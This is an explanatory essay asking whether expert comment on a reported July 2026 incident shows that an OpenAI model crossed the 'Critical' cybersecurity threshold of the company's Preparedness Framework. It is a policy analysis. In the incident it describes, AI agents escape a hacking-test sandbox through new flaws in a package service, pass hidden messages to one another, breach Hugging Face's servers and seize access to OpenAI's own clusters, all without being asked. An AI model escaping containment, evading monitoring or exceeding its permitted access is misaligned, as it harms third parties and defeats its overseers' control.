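# Can expert judgement about one security incident show that an AI model has crossed a catastrophic-risk threshold?

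## What happened in July 2026, and who said a critical threshold had been crossed?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI models when they escaped their closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI admitted this on 21 July. Four days later, Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several experts thought the models had apparently reached "Critical", the higher of the two danger levels in OpenAI's safety policy.

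Under OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while a model at the higher Critical level needs them during development, whatever the release plans. Nolan also quotes a written pledge to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6, its newest public model and one of the two involved, as High. If the experts were right, OpenAI had committed to stop work on at least one model until it specified those safeguards.

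### What the three experts said

Nolan names three people in support of the claim, and they differ in how far they commit themselves.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the AI safety advocacy group Encode AI, came closest to saying that the threshold had been crossed: "it looks awfully like this internally deployed model met the critical criteria for cybersecurity." He presented this as his own reading of the policy, then asked whether OpenAI disputed it and whether the company would have Critical-grade safeguards before it continued.

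Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that follows AI companies. (Fortune misspelled his surname as "Johnson"; the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)* spells it correctly.) On whether the models had hit the threshold, he told Nolan, "I think a plain reading of it would say yes." He said this was because the system had worked alone over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and chained several previously unknown flaws together, though he allowed that the policy's phrase "of all severity levels" might require more serious flaws. Johnston knew the policy well and was already in dispute with OpenAI over it. According to Fortune (2026), his group accused the company in February of releasing an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its High rating required. OpenAI rejected that reading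 of the policy but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, which lobbies on preparing for advanced AI, said, "If this doesn't cross the line into Critical, OpenAI needs to say much more". He meant that the facts looked bad enough for OpenAI to owe an explanation if the models had not crossed the line, but he did not say that they had.

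All three work on policy, law or corporate accountability, and none told Nolan they had examined the models. Their hedges ("looks awfully like", "I think", "if") are about right for people comparing a policy with a press statement. Fortune also hedged its headline with "may".

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold, and neither confirmed nor denied that it had been crossed. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by the company's Safety and Security Committee, followed by a technical report. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) added to its original statement that, once the review was complete, it would take the matter to that committee and to its internal Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI thus acknowledged at least that the framework was relevant to the incident.

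### The incident in outline

A *model* is a trained program, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, usually text, into an output. On its own it cannot access a server. Engineers make it into an *agent* by connecting it to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and running it in a loop where it uses the result of each action to choose the next. The *harness* is the software that connects them. It supplies the tools, the standing instructions, the memory and a limit on how much computation the model may use.

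The distinction between models and agents has some bearing on the claim, because OpenAI assigns its danger levels to models, whereas the intruders at Hugging Face were a large number of agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the culprit was known, described an autonomous system that appeared to run on a harness built for security research. The company said it did not know which model the system used.

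The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Two models took part in the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale in a version with safeguards that the tested one lacked. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and OpenAI's August technical report attributes most of the intrusion to it. Astra, a later model that soon entered the same debate about the Critical threshold, took no part, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

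OpenAI ran the agents in *sandboxes*, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that restrict what code a model can run and whether its actions can reach the outside world. The ExploitGym sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could connect to Artifactory, a program that OpenAI hosted so that agents could install software packages. Artifactory could reach the internet, and the agents got out through it by exploiting a *zero-day*, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about when somebody exploits it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), written the day after the admission, counted at least three such flaws across the two companies' systems.

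A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy that names dangerous levels of ability and the safeguards each one requires. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and its first version dates from December 2023. Nolan describes it as a voluntary commitment, but notes that the European Union's AI Act now requires the leading developers to have such a policy.

The main dates, most of them from OpenAI's later reconstruction, are these:

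- **May to early July.** During training, agents begin leaving notes for one another in Artifactory and find a way to the internet through it. Their activity knocks the service out on 4 July. OpenAI repairs it and resumes its hacking tests on 7 July.
- **8 July.** Agents again reach the internet through Artifactory.
- **11 to 13 July.** Over a weekend and into the Monday, agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, the live machines that run its service.
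- **16 July.** Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. It has reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.
- **17 July.** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder has reached OpenAI's data.
- **19 to 20 July.** An internal alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face.
- **21 July.** OpenAI publicly admits that its models were responsible.
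- **25 July.** Fortune publishes the experts' statements.
- **26 August.** OpenAI publishes its technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study risks from AI systems, publish a separate analysis the same day.

The three experts spoke a month before the detailed accounts were available. On 25 July, the public had mainly two short company statements. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article from the day before, reported that outsiders could not yet say how long the agents had run, whether they had worked together, or what instructions they had received. Several of the specialists Booth interviewed stressed that these gaps made the severity hard to judge. The August reports answered the first two questions. The exact instructions were still missing, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging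 Face* (Forlini, 2026). The later accounts also changed parts of the story, including why the agents targeted Hugging Face.

They came with no public ruling on the internal research model. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. It treated the Hugging Face incident as a separate development and did not say which level the intruding model had reached. The technical report's ten sections run from the test environment to a plan of action, and none is about the threshold.

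### Other readings of the same event

Many people were alarmed that week, but few were talking about the threshold. Nate Soares, who directs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, called the incident a warning shot in an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. The same report quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio calling it a "wake-up call". Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, asked in TIME what to expect of much more powerful models if this one could not be contained. These worries are about control and the direction of AI development, and a person could share them all without having an opinion on whether a particular model meets a definition in OpenAI's policy.

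The calmer commentators mostly did not discuss the threshold either. John Thickstun, an assistant professor of computer science at Cornell University who studies ways of controlling what AI models do, told the Associated Press that cyberattacks are as old as the internet, and that the abilities that let a model attack also let it analyse threats and build defences. The agency grouped him with experts who saw the hack as part of the trial and error of improving such systems and no cause for panic, under a subheading that used its own phrase, "growing pains". Thickstun also questioned OpenAI's motives. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he thought investors take its stories of danger as signs of power.

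This counts against the experts in Fortune less than it may seem to. A model can meet the definition of Critical without anyone having reason to panic, and its skills are no less advanced because they are also useful in defence. The point about motive gives some reason not to take OpenAI's adjectives, such as "unprecedented", at face value. It gives much weaker reason to doubt the intrusion itself, which Hugging Face had found, analysed and reported to the police before OpenAI came forward.

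Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety contractor at OpenAI, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that an environment from which agents may fetch software packages was never sealed. On her account, some of what looked like skill on the models' part was a weakness in the sandbox. She has a point about the escape, though the agents still had to find and exploit an unknown flaw to get out. The weakness of OpenAI's sandbox also does not explain what they then did inside Hugging Face.

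Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, argued instead that the hack should not have surprised anyone who had followed the tests. In trials by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol could already take over realistic simulations of a corporate network. It had also found new zero-day vulnerabilities in widely used software when it was evaluated by Irregular, a firm that specialises in such testing. Epoch AI distinguished the models' ability to carry out the hack from the fact that they did it unasked. These are usually called *capability*, what a model can do, and *propensity*, what it tends to do without being told. Much of the public shock was about propensity, although OpenAI's thresholds concern capability.

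Epoch AI's argument could support either of two conclusions. If earlier tests had already shown this level of skill and OpenAI chose High after reviewing them, the intrusion is weak evidence of anything higher. Alternatively, OpenAI may have set the level too low before the incident, and the intrusion exposed the mistake. Epoch AI did not say which, and its article does not discuss the Preparedness Framework.

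### Four questions in one claim

The claim that "the models reached Critical" combines four questions that require different kinds of evidence.

Johnston's hesitation over "all severity levels" concerns what the threshold means. He could know every detail of the intrusion and still not know whether the policy's wording covers it. A careful reader of the policy can make progress on this question without access to the models, and it is the question the three experts were best placed to address.

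To establish what happened, investigators need logs and forensic evidence of which flaws the agents used, which of those flaws were new, how well defended the target was, and whether any human steered the work. In July, the two companies held nearly all of this evidence, and the conduct of one of them was in question.

Possible causes of the attack include the models' ability, the missing filters, the package service that left a way out, the number of agents, and the amount of computation, which in some runs far exceeded what OpenAI's customers get. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages on an improvised board, of which about 700 joined the attack. The same model might have failed if OpenAI had run a single agent with an ordinary amount of computation.

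A capability threshold describes what a model can do across some range of cases, and this intrusion is one case. The agents got into Hugging Face through the way its servers processed uploaded datasets. The break-in does not show whether they could have done as much to a bank, or to a second company with a different weakness.

Answering one of the four questions doesn't settle the others. Somebody might accept the whole factual account but deny that the wording fits, or accept both and think the set-up explains much of what happened. Calvin's sentence combines all four questions, as any short quotation to a reporter would, and Nolan's article includes little about the last two. On 25 July, hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have said much about those two.

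## What does a "Critical" threshold require, and who decides that it is met?

Under the 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions.

One condition, called the *exploit condition* here, concerns finding flaws and building the means to use them. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if, with tools but "without human intervention", it can find flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". The other, the *attack condition*, concerns whole operations. It covers a model that needs "only a high level desired goal" to plan "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" and carry them out from start to finish.

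The attack condition requires less breadth. It doesn't specify many targets, a range of severity or critical systems, so a model that could run inventive attacks on well-defended companies might meet it even if it couldn't break into a power station's controls.

### Which words have a measure

The clearest terms in the cell are "functional" and "zero-day". Investigators can test whether an exploit works, and the software's maker can confirm that it did not know about the flaw. OpenAI does not define the other phrases. An investigator with good records could still find evidence relevant to each one, but would have to decide what counts as meeting it.

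| Phrase | What an investigator could check | What OpenAI leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "all severity levels" | How serious each flaw is on an industry scale | Which scale, and whether every level has to appear |
| "many" | A count of systems | The number |
| "hardened" | Patches, past audits, active defences | How good the defences must be |
| "critical systems" | What depends on the system | Whether only infrastructure counts, or widely used software too |
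| "without human intervention" | Logs of human input after the start | Whether one hint or one restart spoils the run |
| "novel" | Earlier uses of the same flaw or method | Whether a new mixture of old methods counts |
| "only a high level desired goal" | The instructions that the model received | How much detail turns a goal into a plan |

Tyler Johnston hesitated over OpenAI's phrase "all severity levels." The phrase most likely means that the flaws a model finds must include some at the top of the severity range. The usual industry scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, runs from 0 to 10. Taken literally, the phrase would require trivial flaws as well as grave ones, which would be odd because a model that finds the gravest flaws can presumably find the rest. It also can't sensibly mean every level in every system, because a well-defended system may have no grave flaws left. If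 the first reading is correct, Johnston was right to question the phrase, and the next step is to check how serious the worst flaws were.

"Hardened" causes more trouble, because it has to distinguish Critical from High. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". The attack condition for Critical omits "reasonably" and also requires the strategy to be novel. OpenAI doesn't define degrees of hardness, so two honest readers could disagree about whether the same attack is High or Critical.

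OpenAI gives a hint about what counts as "novel" in the next column, where it explains why Critical capabilities are dangerous. Its examples of novel operations are ones that use new zero-days or new methods of command and control (the channel through which an attacker steers machines already broken into). By that standard, any attack that uses a new zero-day is novel. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* suggests that novelty alone may not take a model past High. OpenAI (2026) published this document on 28 May to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It has a three-tier scale for hacking, in which Tier 3 repeats the Critical wording almost exactly and Tier 2 has the wording of High. The Tier 2 examples already include a model that shows "technical novelty in the discovery and exploitation" of useful flaws.

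The Tier 3 examples are also looser than the definition they illustrate. They include finding and exploiting unknown flaws autonomously, directing a campaign, adapting to strong defences and keeping an operation going without a human. None includes a minimum number of systems or a range of severity.

OpenAI paraphrased the threshold even more loosely on 1 September 2026, when it placed a model, Astra, at Critical for the first time. It wrote in *Path to Astra* that the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This paraphrase omits the severity levels and the critical systems. It also lowers the bar for autonomy, because a model that needed a person to step in twice during a long operation would still meet it. The omissions may be accidental, since this was a summary for general readers and OpenAI's *Responding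 to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had restated the definition nearly in full on 7 August. They are still a reason to doubt that OpenAI applies every word of the table literally.

### What sets Critical apart from High

In OpenAI's general definitions, High capabilities make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while Critical capabilities bring "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". Severe harm here means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The governance framework uses much lower figures, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

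OpenAI uses these figures to choose which abilities to track and to explain why a level matters, but they are not part of the test for a model. A model that found serious flaws in industrial control software and reported them all to the makers could be Critical without having harmed anyone. A mediocre model could also do great damage if a careless company connected it to the wrong machines. The modest known damage at Hugging Face is therefore evidence against the model being Critical only if it reflects a limit on what the model could have done.

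OpenAI pledges to halt development of a Critical model only until it has specified what would meet "a Critical standard", so writing the standard is enough to end the halt. While development continues, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework's appendix illustrates safeguards only for High, so in April 2025 the Critical standard had yet to be written, and OpenAI would judge whether it was good enough. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the new arrangement a large retreat from the 2023 version, under which OpenAI could not train a model for as long as it remained a critical risk.

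A Critical rating does not keep a model off the market either. OpenAI also rates GPT-6.1 Terra Critical, but in October 2026 it put the model on sale to ordinary subscribers with the protections it had built for Astra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

### What "can" means

Both conditions describe what a model *can* do, but an incident is something a model *did*. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin connect the two in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, borrowing from work on human abilities. Roughly, they hold that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

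They are concerned with general abilities rather than abilities tied to a particular moment. In their baseball example, saying that Jian can hit a home run is different from saying that Jian can hit one off the next pitch. OpenAI's thresholds are claims about general abilities. The July intrusion shows directly that the agents could break into Hugging Face that weekend with that equipment, but inferring a general ability from this requires further argument.

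"Tried" is in quotation marks because Harding and Sharadin do not want to assume that models have intentions. The word separates capability from propensity, and OpenAI's test procedure does much the same in practice. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, at the highest settings and with the best available harness, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. A model can therefore be Critical on such a test without ever attacking anything unasked, and constant attacks do not make a model Critical if they fail.

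The framework deals with propensity under safeguards. It allows OpenAI to argue that a model is safe because it reliably follows instructions, and it lists "trying to escape a container" among the behaviours that would count against that argument. The July agents' decision to leave their sandbox unasked therefore bears on whether the safeguards worked, while the skill they needed to get out bears on the threshold.

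"Reliably" is harder to apply to OpenAI's conditions, which do not contain the word, and an attacker can usually try again. Suppose a model breaks into a given kind of target in 2 per cent of attempts, which few people would call reliable. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. The model therefore has the capability if a trial means a campaign of 200 runs, but not if it means a single run. Harding and Sharadin's account can work with either definition, since they ask testers to fix the test cases and say what counts as success. OpenAI's framework does not specify which to use. For a threshold about catastrophe, the campaign seems the better unit, at least where failed attempts take the attacker little effort or money and do not alert the defender.

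It is similarly unclear what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function and treat most of the software around it as background conditions, though they add that very elaborate scaffolding may be best regarded as creating a new model. OpenAI's exploit condition concerns a "tool-augmented" model. That wording includes the harness but doesn't limit it, or specify whether hundreds of agents passing messages to one another are still one model with tools.

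Even a well-run test may measure the wrong thing. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who claims he can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries. Testing him on Yuan vases is informative about that claim only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. A hacking benchmark has the same problem when its targets differ from hardened critical systems. An incident has the considerable advantage of a real target, but nobody chose that target to represent other targets.

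### Who decides, and on what evidence

OpenAI decides whether a model has met the threshold. It starts with automated tests, which the framework calls scalable evaluations. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. The framework does not include these scores, though in practice they supply much of the precision that its undefined phrases lack.

The results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert hackers, consultations or outside evaluators. It then sends its recommendations to OpenAI's chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, who makes all final decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review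 those decisions and require reports on them, and the board can reverse the decisions.

Leadership also appoints the advisory group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. Under Appendix B, leadership can act without the group, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique written when the text was new, advised readers to think of OpenAI as "doing whatever leadership wants". Its author, who openly distrusts the company, did not expect any internal body to object successfully. That is a guess about how people will behave, but the written powers partly support it, since only the board can overrule the chief executive.

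The rules allow a broad range of evidence, including an intrusion like July's. Under section 3.3, a determination draws on test results and on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The section's one example is about how sound the test methods were and does not mention incidents, but OpenAI's governance framework lists investigations of serious incidents among the sources for assessing risk.

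OpenAI's advisory group "may opt" to get independent views on the evidence from experts on the danger in question, and those views then form part of the analysis. Nathan Calvin, Johnston and Peter Wildeford were outside that process when they spoke to a reporter, and did not have the internal evidence. OpenAI did cite "expert assessments", along with its own test results, when it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, but it did not name the experts.

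How much proof the group needs is less clear. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may bring out more. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that such tests are meant to find an upper bound, and that OpenAI should add a safety margin to its results. The governance framework, published a year later, partly addresses this objection. In it, OpenAI writes that some tests can help rule out a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that a model has reached it. OpenAI also writes that it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it was "unable to rule out" that possibility, even without direct evidence.

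If OpenAI followed that practice after an incident, the incident would only have to leave OpenAI unable to show that the model was not Critical, which is a much easier standard to meet than proving that it was. But OpenAI describes the practice as something it has done out of caution and does not promise to follow it every time. With Astra, OpenAI tightened its controls at once, but 25 days passed between "cannot rule out" and the formal designation.

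The procedure is rather poorly suited to the internal research model, which did most of the July intrusion. Routine testing happens before deployment, and OpenAI never meant to release this model. The framework does cover agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier, and OpenAI can choose to test a model during development if it forecasts severe risk. The advisory group decides doubtful cases. But OpenAI's promise to publish results applies to "major deployments", so it could have reached a determination on this model without announcing it. That may be why there is no public ruling.

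Outsiders have since gained more access, but no part in the decision. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the assignments described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will study alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and none will decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The same month, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its own judgements about whether its protections suffice "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That sounds weaker than the April 2025 text, which has the group assess every deployment in scope, but it appeared in a blog post and doesn't change the policy.

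### An earlier quarrel over wording

OpenAI applies the framework, so it also interprets it. Its dispute with Johnston's Midas Project in February 2026 over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the meaning of the words "in conjunction with".

In the High row for cybersecurity, the column of required safeguards includes protection against *misalignment*, which means a model acting against its developer's intentions. The only condition in that column is that OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. In the risks column beside it, OpenAI writes that a model able to get past its sandboxes and monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without a person directing them. The Midas Project concluded that High hacking ability was enough to trigger the safeguards, while OpenAI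 held that the model also had to have long-range autonomy.

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, since an exception that large belongs in the column that lists the duties. OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, though, because a safeguard exists to meet a risk, and OpenAI had included the condition in its description of this risk. A footnote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had raised the problem well before any model was in dispute. It suggests that the misalignment safeguards may apply only with long-range autonomy, and adds, "it's not clear".

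OpenAI listed long-range autonomy as a *research category*, meaning that it was studying the ability but had not yet set a formal threshold for it. Outsiders therefore had no published standard for checking whether OpenAI's extra condition applied. They are in a similar position with the phrases in the Critical row, where the developer's reading is again the first that counts. The disputed passage also bears more directly on what happened in July, because the framework already associates the risk of a model getting past OpenAI's own sandbox with High. An escape therefore does not by itself point to Critical.

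### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before it had one. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In a post that day, OpenAI called for a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Two weeks later it designated Astra Critical under the existing framework.

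Most of that text dates back to 2023, according to Axios. Thezvi compared the 2025 revision with the earlier version and found the cybersecurity thresholds "reworded but essentially unchanged", but also worried about how quickly a model might go from High to Critical. The experts who spoke in July 2026 were therefore applying a definition whose substance OpenAI wrote well before it had models that came close to meeting it.

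OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December. Its publications so far concern training and containment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes that any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) should continue only if it has a structured written argument about risk. It also mentions that a framework to "codify these practices" is in preparation. A month later, Help Net Security still quoted the April 2025 thresholds when it reported Terra's Critical rating.

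Around the beginning of December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed common capability limits for the whole industry. OpenAI would base them mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts what comes next in a text, together with other evaluations. A company whose model was about to pass a limit would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The proposal is addressed to other developers and governments and does not change the cybersecurity threshold.

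Perplexity would at least provide a number, unlike the terms "hardened" and "many". But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has released, because they come from the company's internal code. Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts text, which is very different from whether it can break into well-defended systems by itself, the ability that the Critical threshold was written to identify.

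## Taken at face value, does the Hugging Face incident meet the wording?

If the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August is entirely accurate, the break-in at Hugging Face does not meet the exploit condition, mainly because the new flaws were in too few systems. It meets the attack condition on an ordinary reading, although OpenAI would have a respectable argument for keeping the model at High.

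### What the agents found and how far they got

Only some of the weaknesses the agents used were new. OpenAI describes at least four previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, the package service the agents used to leave their sandbox. One gave them administrator rights over the service in June. They used the others to reach the internet, replace a trusted file with their own and, on 13 July, run their own code on the service.

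At Hugging Face, the agents attacked the software that processes uploaded datasets. One specially made dataset caused a server to reveal its credentials, and another caused a server to run the agents' commands. OpenAI classes both flaws as zero-days in the shorter account it published the same day. That brings the total to at least six zero-days, up from the minimum of three that Epoch AI could count in July.

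Other parts of the operation needed less skill. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, all with permission to write to the site. On 19 July agents exploited a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, by adapting an already published exploit to their own machine. They did this on OpenAI's servers six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face, so it played no part in the break-in.

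The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of 11 July, and eventually ran code on 41 production workers, the live servers that handle datasets. They obtained root access (unrestricted control) on at least one production machine. In under 13 hours they went from a single worker to administrator-level or machine-level access in several clusters (groups of computers that a company manages as one).

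"Administrator-level" needs some qualification. In one passage OpenAI describes the access to the main cluster as "read-only", which would have let the agents list its contents but not change them. The agents did make changes elsewhere, starting a program in a connected cluster with access to the host machine's files and altering a private code repository, though Hugging Face never put that alteration into use. They also downloaded four private repositories.

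Agents running the internal research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private data. When one of them tried to read the cluster's secrets, Hugging Face's permissions stopped it. Reproducing an exploit that another model found is much weaker evidence of ability than finding it, so the case for Critical depends on what the internal research model did.

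### The two conditions, phrase by phrase

In the table, "met" means only that the reported events fit the phrase, not that the model could do the same again elsewhere.

| Condition | Phrase | What OpenAI reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | "functional zero-day exploits" | At least six new flaws, all exploited | Met |
| Exploit | "all severity levels" | Flaws that gave control of a service; no new operating-system flaw identified; no severity scores | Unclear |
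| Exploit | "many" | New flaws in one software product and one company's dataset service | Not met |
| Exploit | "hardened" | The words "hardened production environments", without an assessment of the defences | Unclear |
| Exploit | "real-world critical systems" | Live servers at Hugging Face; OpenAI's own research systems | Real-world: met. Critical: unclear |
| Exploit | "without human intervention" | No human directed the attack | Met |
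| Attack | "devise and execute end-to-end" | A complete route from leaked credentials to administrator-level access and copied data | Met |
| Attack | "novel strategies" | New flaws combined with leaked credentials and familiar techniques | Unclear, leaning towards met |
| Attack | "hardened targets" | As for "hardened" above | Unclear |
| Attack | "only a high level desired goal" | Instructions to solve hacking tasks, none of which concerned Hugging Face | Probably met |

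### The exploit condition

The incident doesn't meet the exploit condition, which requires "many", because the new flaws were in only two places, Artifactory and Hugging Face's dataset software. The 41 workers don't count as many because they were all doing the same job with the same software, and an attacker who can break into one can usually break into the rest. The agents did get into other services, but without much difficulty. According to OpenAI, they used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four of them. They also took over an application that a customer was running without a login requirement on Modal, a cloud platform.

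If OpenAI's "systems" means installations rather than products, a single flaw in popular software might be enough. Many companies run Artifactory, for example, so one new flaw in it could open a large number of systems. OpenAI's later practice lends this reading some support. The main examples it published for Astra in September came from a browser and an operating system. In November it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports large numbers of flaws in two products: the model helped to develop working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, and researchers used it to find 81 serious ones in the Firefox browser.

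But a package service, unlike browsers and kernels, is not among the most widely used and closely examined software in the world. Even on the generous count, two or three kinds of target at Hugging Face and OpenAI are weak evidence for "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's general claim in August was more modest. It said its models could exploit weaknesses "across multiple computer systems" and did not call those systems hardened or critical.

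The incident does not demonstrate the exploit condition, because the agents attacked only a narrow range of targets. It is also poor evidence that the model could not have met the condition, since the agents were looking for the answers to one test and had little reason to attack more widely.

It is unclear whether any of the targets were "critical". Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but it does not run anything like a power grid. However, in the risk column beside the threshold, OpenAI says that hacking military systems, industrial systems or "OpenAI infrastructure" could lead to catastrophe. Agents attacked OpenAI's infrastructure, and on 19 July they gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

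That takeover is hard to attribute to the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI traces it to a separate internal model from the same family as Astra, with different later training. Agents running that model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory, and then moved on to the cluster. A determination applies to one model at a time, so an assessor could not simply combine the achievements of all the models OpenAI was running in July.

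#### Johnston's point about the kernel

Tyler Johnston questioned "all severity levels", telling Nolan that the threshold might require a more severe class of flaw, such as one giving "kernel-level" access. The kernel controls a machine's memory, files and programs, so an attacker who controls it can get around most of the other protections.

The technical report supports his caution. The agents got root access at Hugging Face by using permissions in the cluster's management system, and OpenAI mentions no kernel flaw in that step. The kernel exploit of 19 July was real, but it used a publicly known flaw. The exploit condition requires a model to "identify and develop" zero-days. Adapting a published exploit takes less skill than that, even if fitting it to a particular machine takes some work.

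An earlier episode could matter more. On 9 July, two agents running the internal research model independently obtained root access to the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. OpenAI does not explain how. If they found a new kernel flaw, that would resolve much of Johnston's doubt, but if they exploited a careless configuration, the episode would be very weak evidence of severity.

Johnston's kernel example is also a questionable test of severity. On the usual industry scale, a kernel flaw that requires the attacker to be on the machine already often scores lower than a flaw that lets an outsider run code over a network. The agents found flaws closer to the second kind, and although OpenAI gives no scores, some would probably rank near the top. Taken literally, "all severity levels" may therefore be closer to being met than Johnston feared. His example is a better test of "hardened",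 because skilled people have been searching the Linux kernel for flaws for decades, so new ones are hard to find.

### The attack condition

The attack condition does not require "many" of anything or a range of severity, so the experts have a stronger case here. Much of their support comes from OpenAI's own statements. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that the incident showed that advanced models could find and exploit "novel attack paths" in real systems without seeing the source code. In August it wrote that autonomous agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", and its shorter account mentions dangerous actions "that no human directed". Together, these statements come very close to the wording of the attack condition.

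But OpenAI was not applying its framework when it wrote these remarks. The one about hardened environments comes from a passage where OpenAI advised other companies to improve their security, so it had reason to stress that well-run companies were also at risk. OpenAI could fairly reply that it was using "hardened" in the everyday sense, but it has not said whether it was.

#### Was Hugging Face hardened?

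The reported evidence is mixed, but several details do not suggest that Hugging Face's defences were especially strong. A public dataset contained valid credentials, although users rather than Hugging Face may be to blame for that. The company's servers ran code hidden in an uploaded dataset without isolating it. The agents then used a key from one compromised worker to get a list of about 54 destinations in the company's systems.

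On the other hand, Hugging Face's permissions stopped the GPT-5.6 Sol agent, and the company had network protections around its source code. The agents got past those protections by using stolen credentials to join the company's private network. Hardened systems have flaws too, so a successful break-in doesn't by itself show that the target was weak. If it did, no system that was broken into could count as hardened.

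Artifactory may be a better example of a hardened target. On 5 July OpenAI's security team found that the company's own agents had taken over the service. The team strengthened it against their attacks by rebuilding it, removing the shared credentials and blocking the routes it knew about, though the leaders of the response did not yet realise that the agents were using the service as a message board. The agents' first three recorded attempts to reach outside websites then failed, but within two days of the rebuild they were back on the internet by another route.

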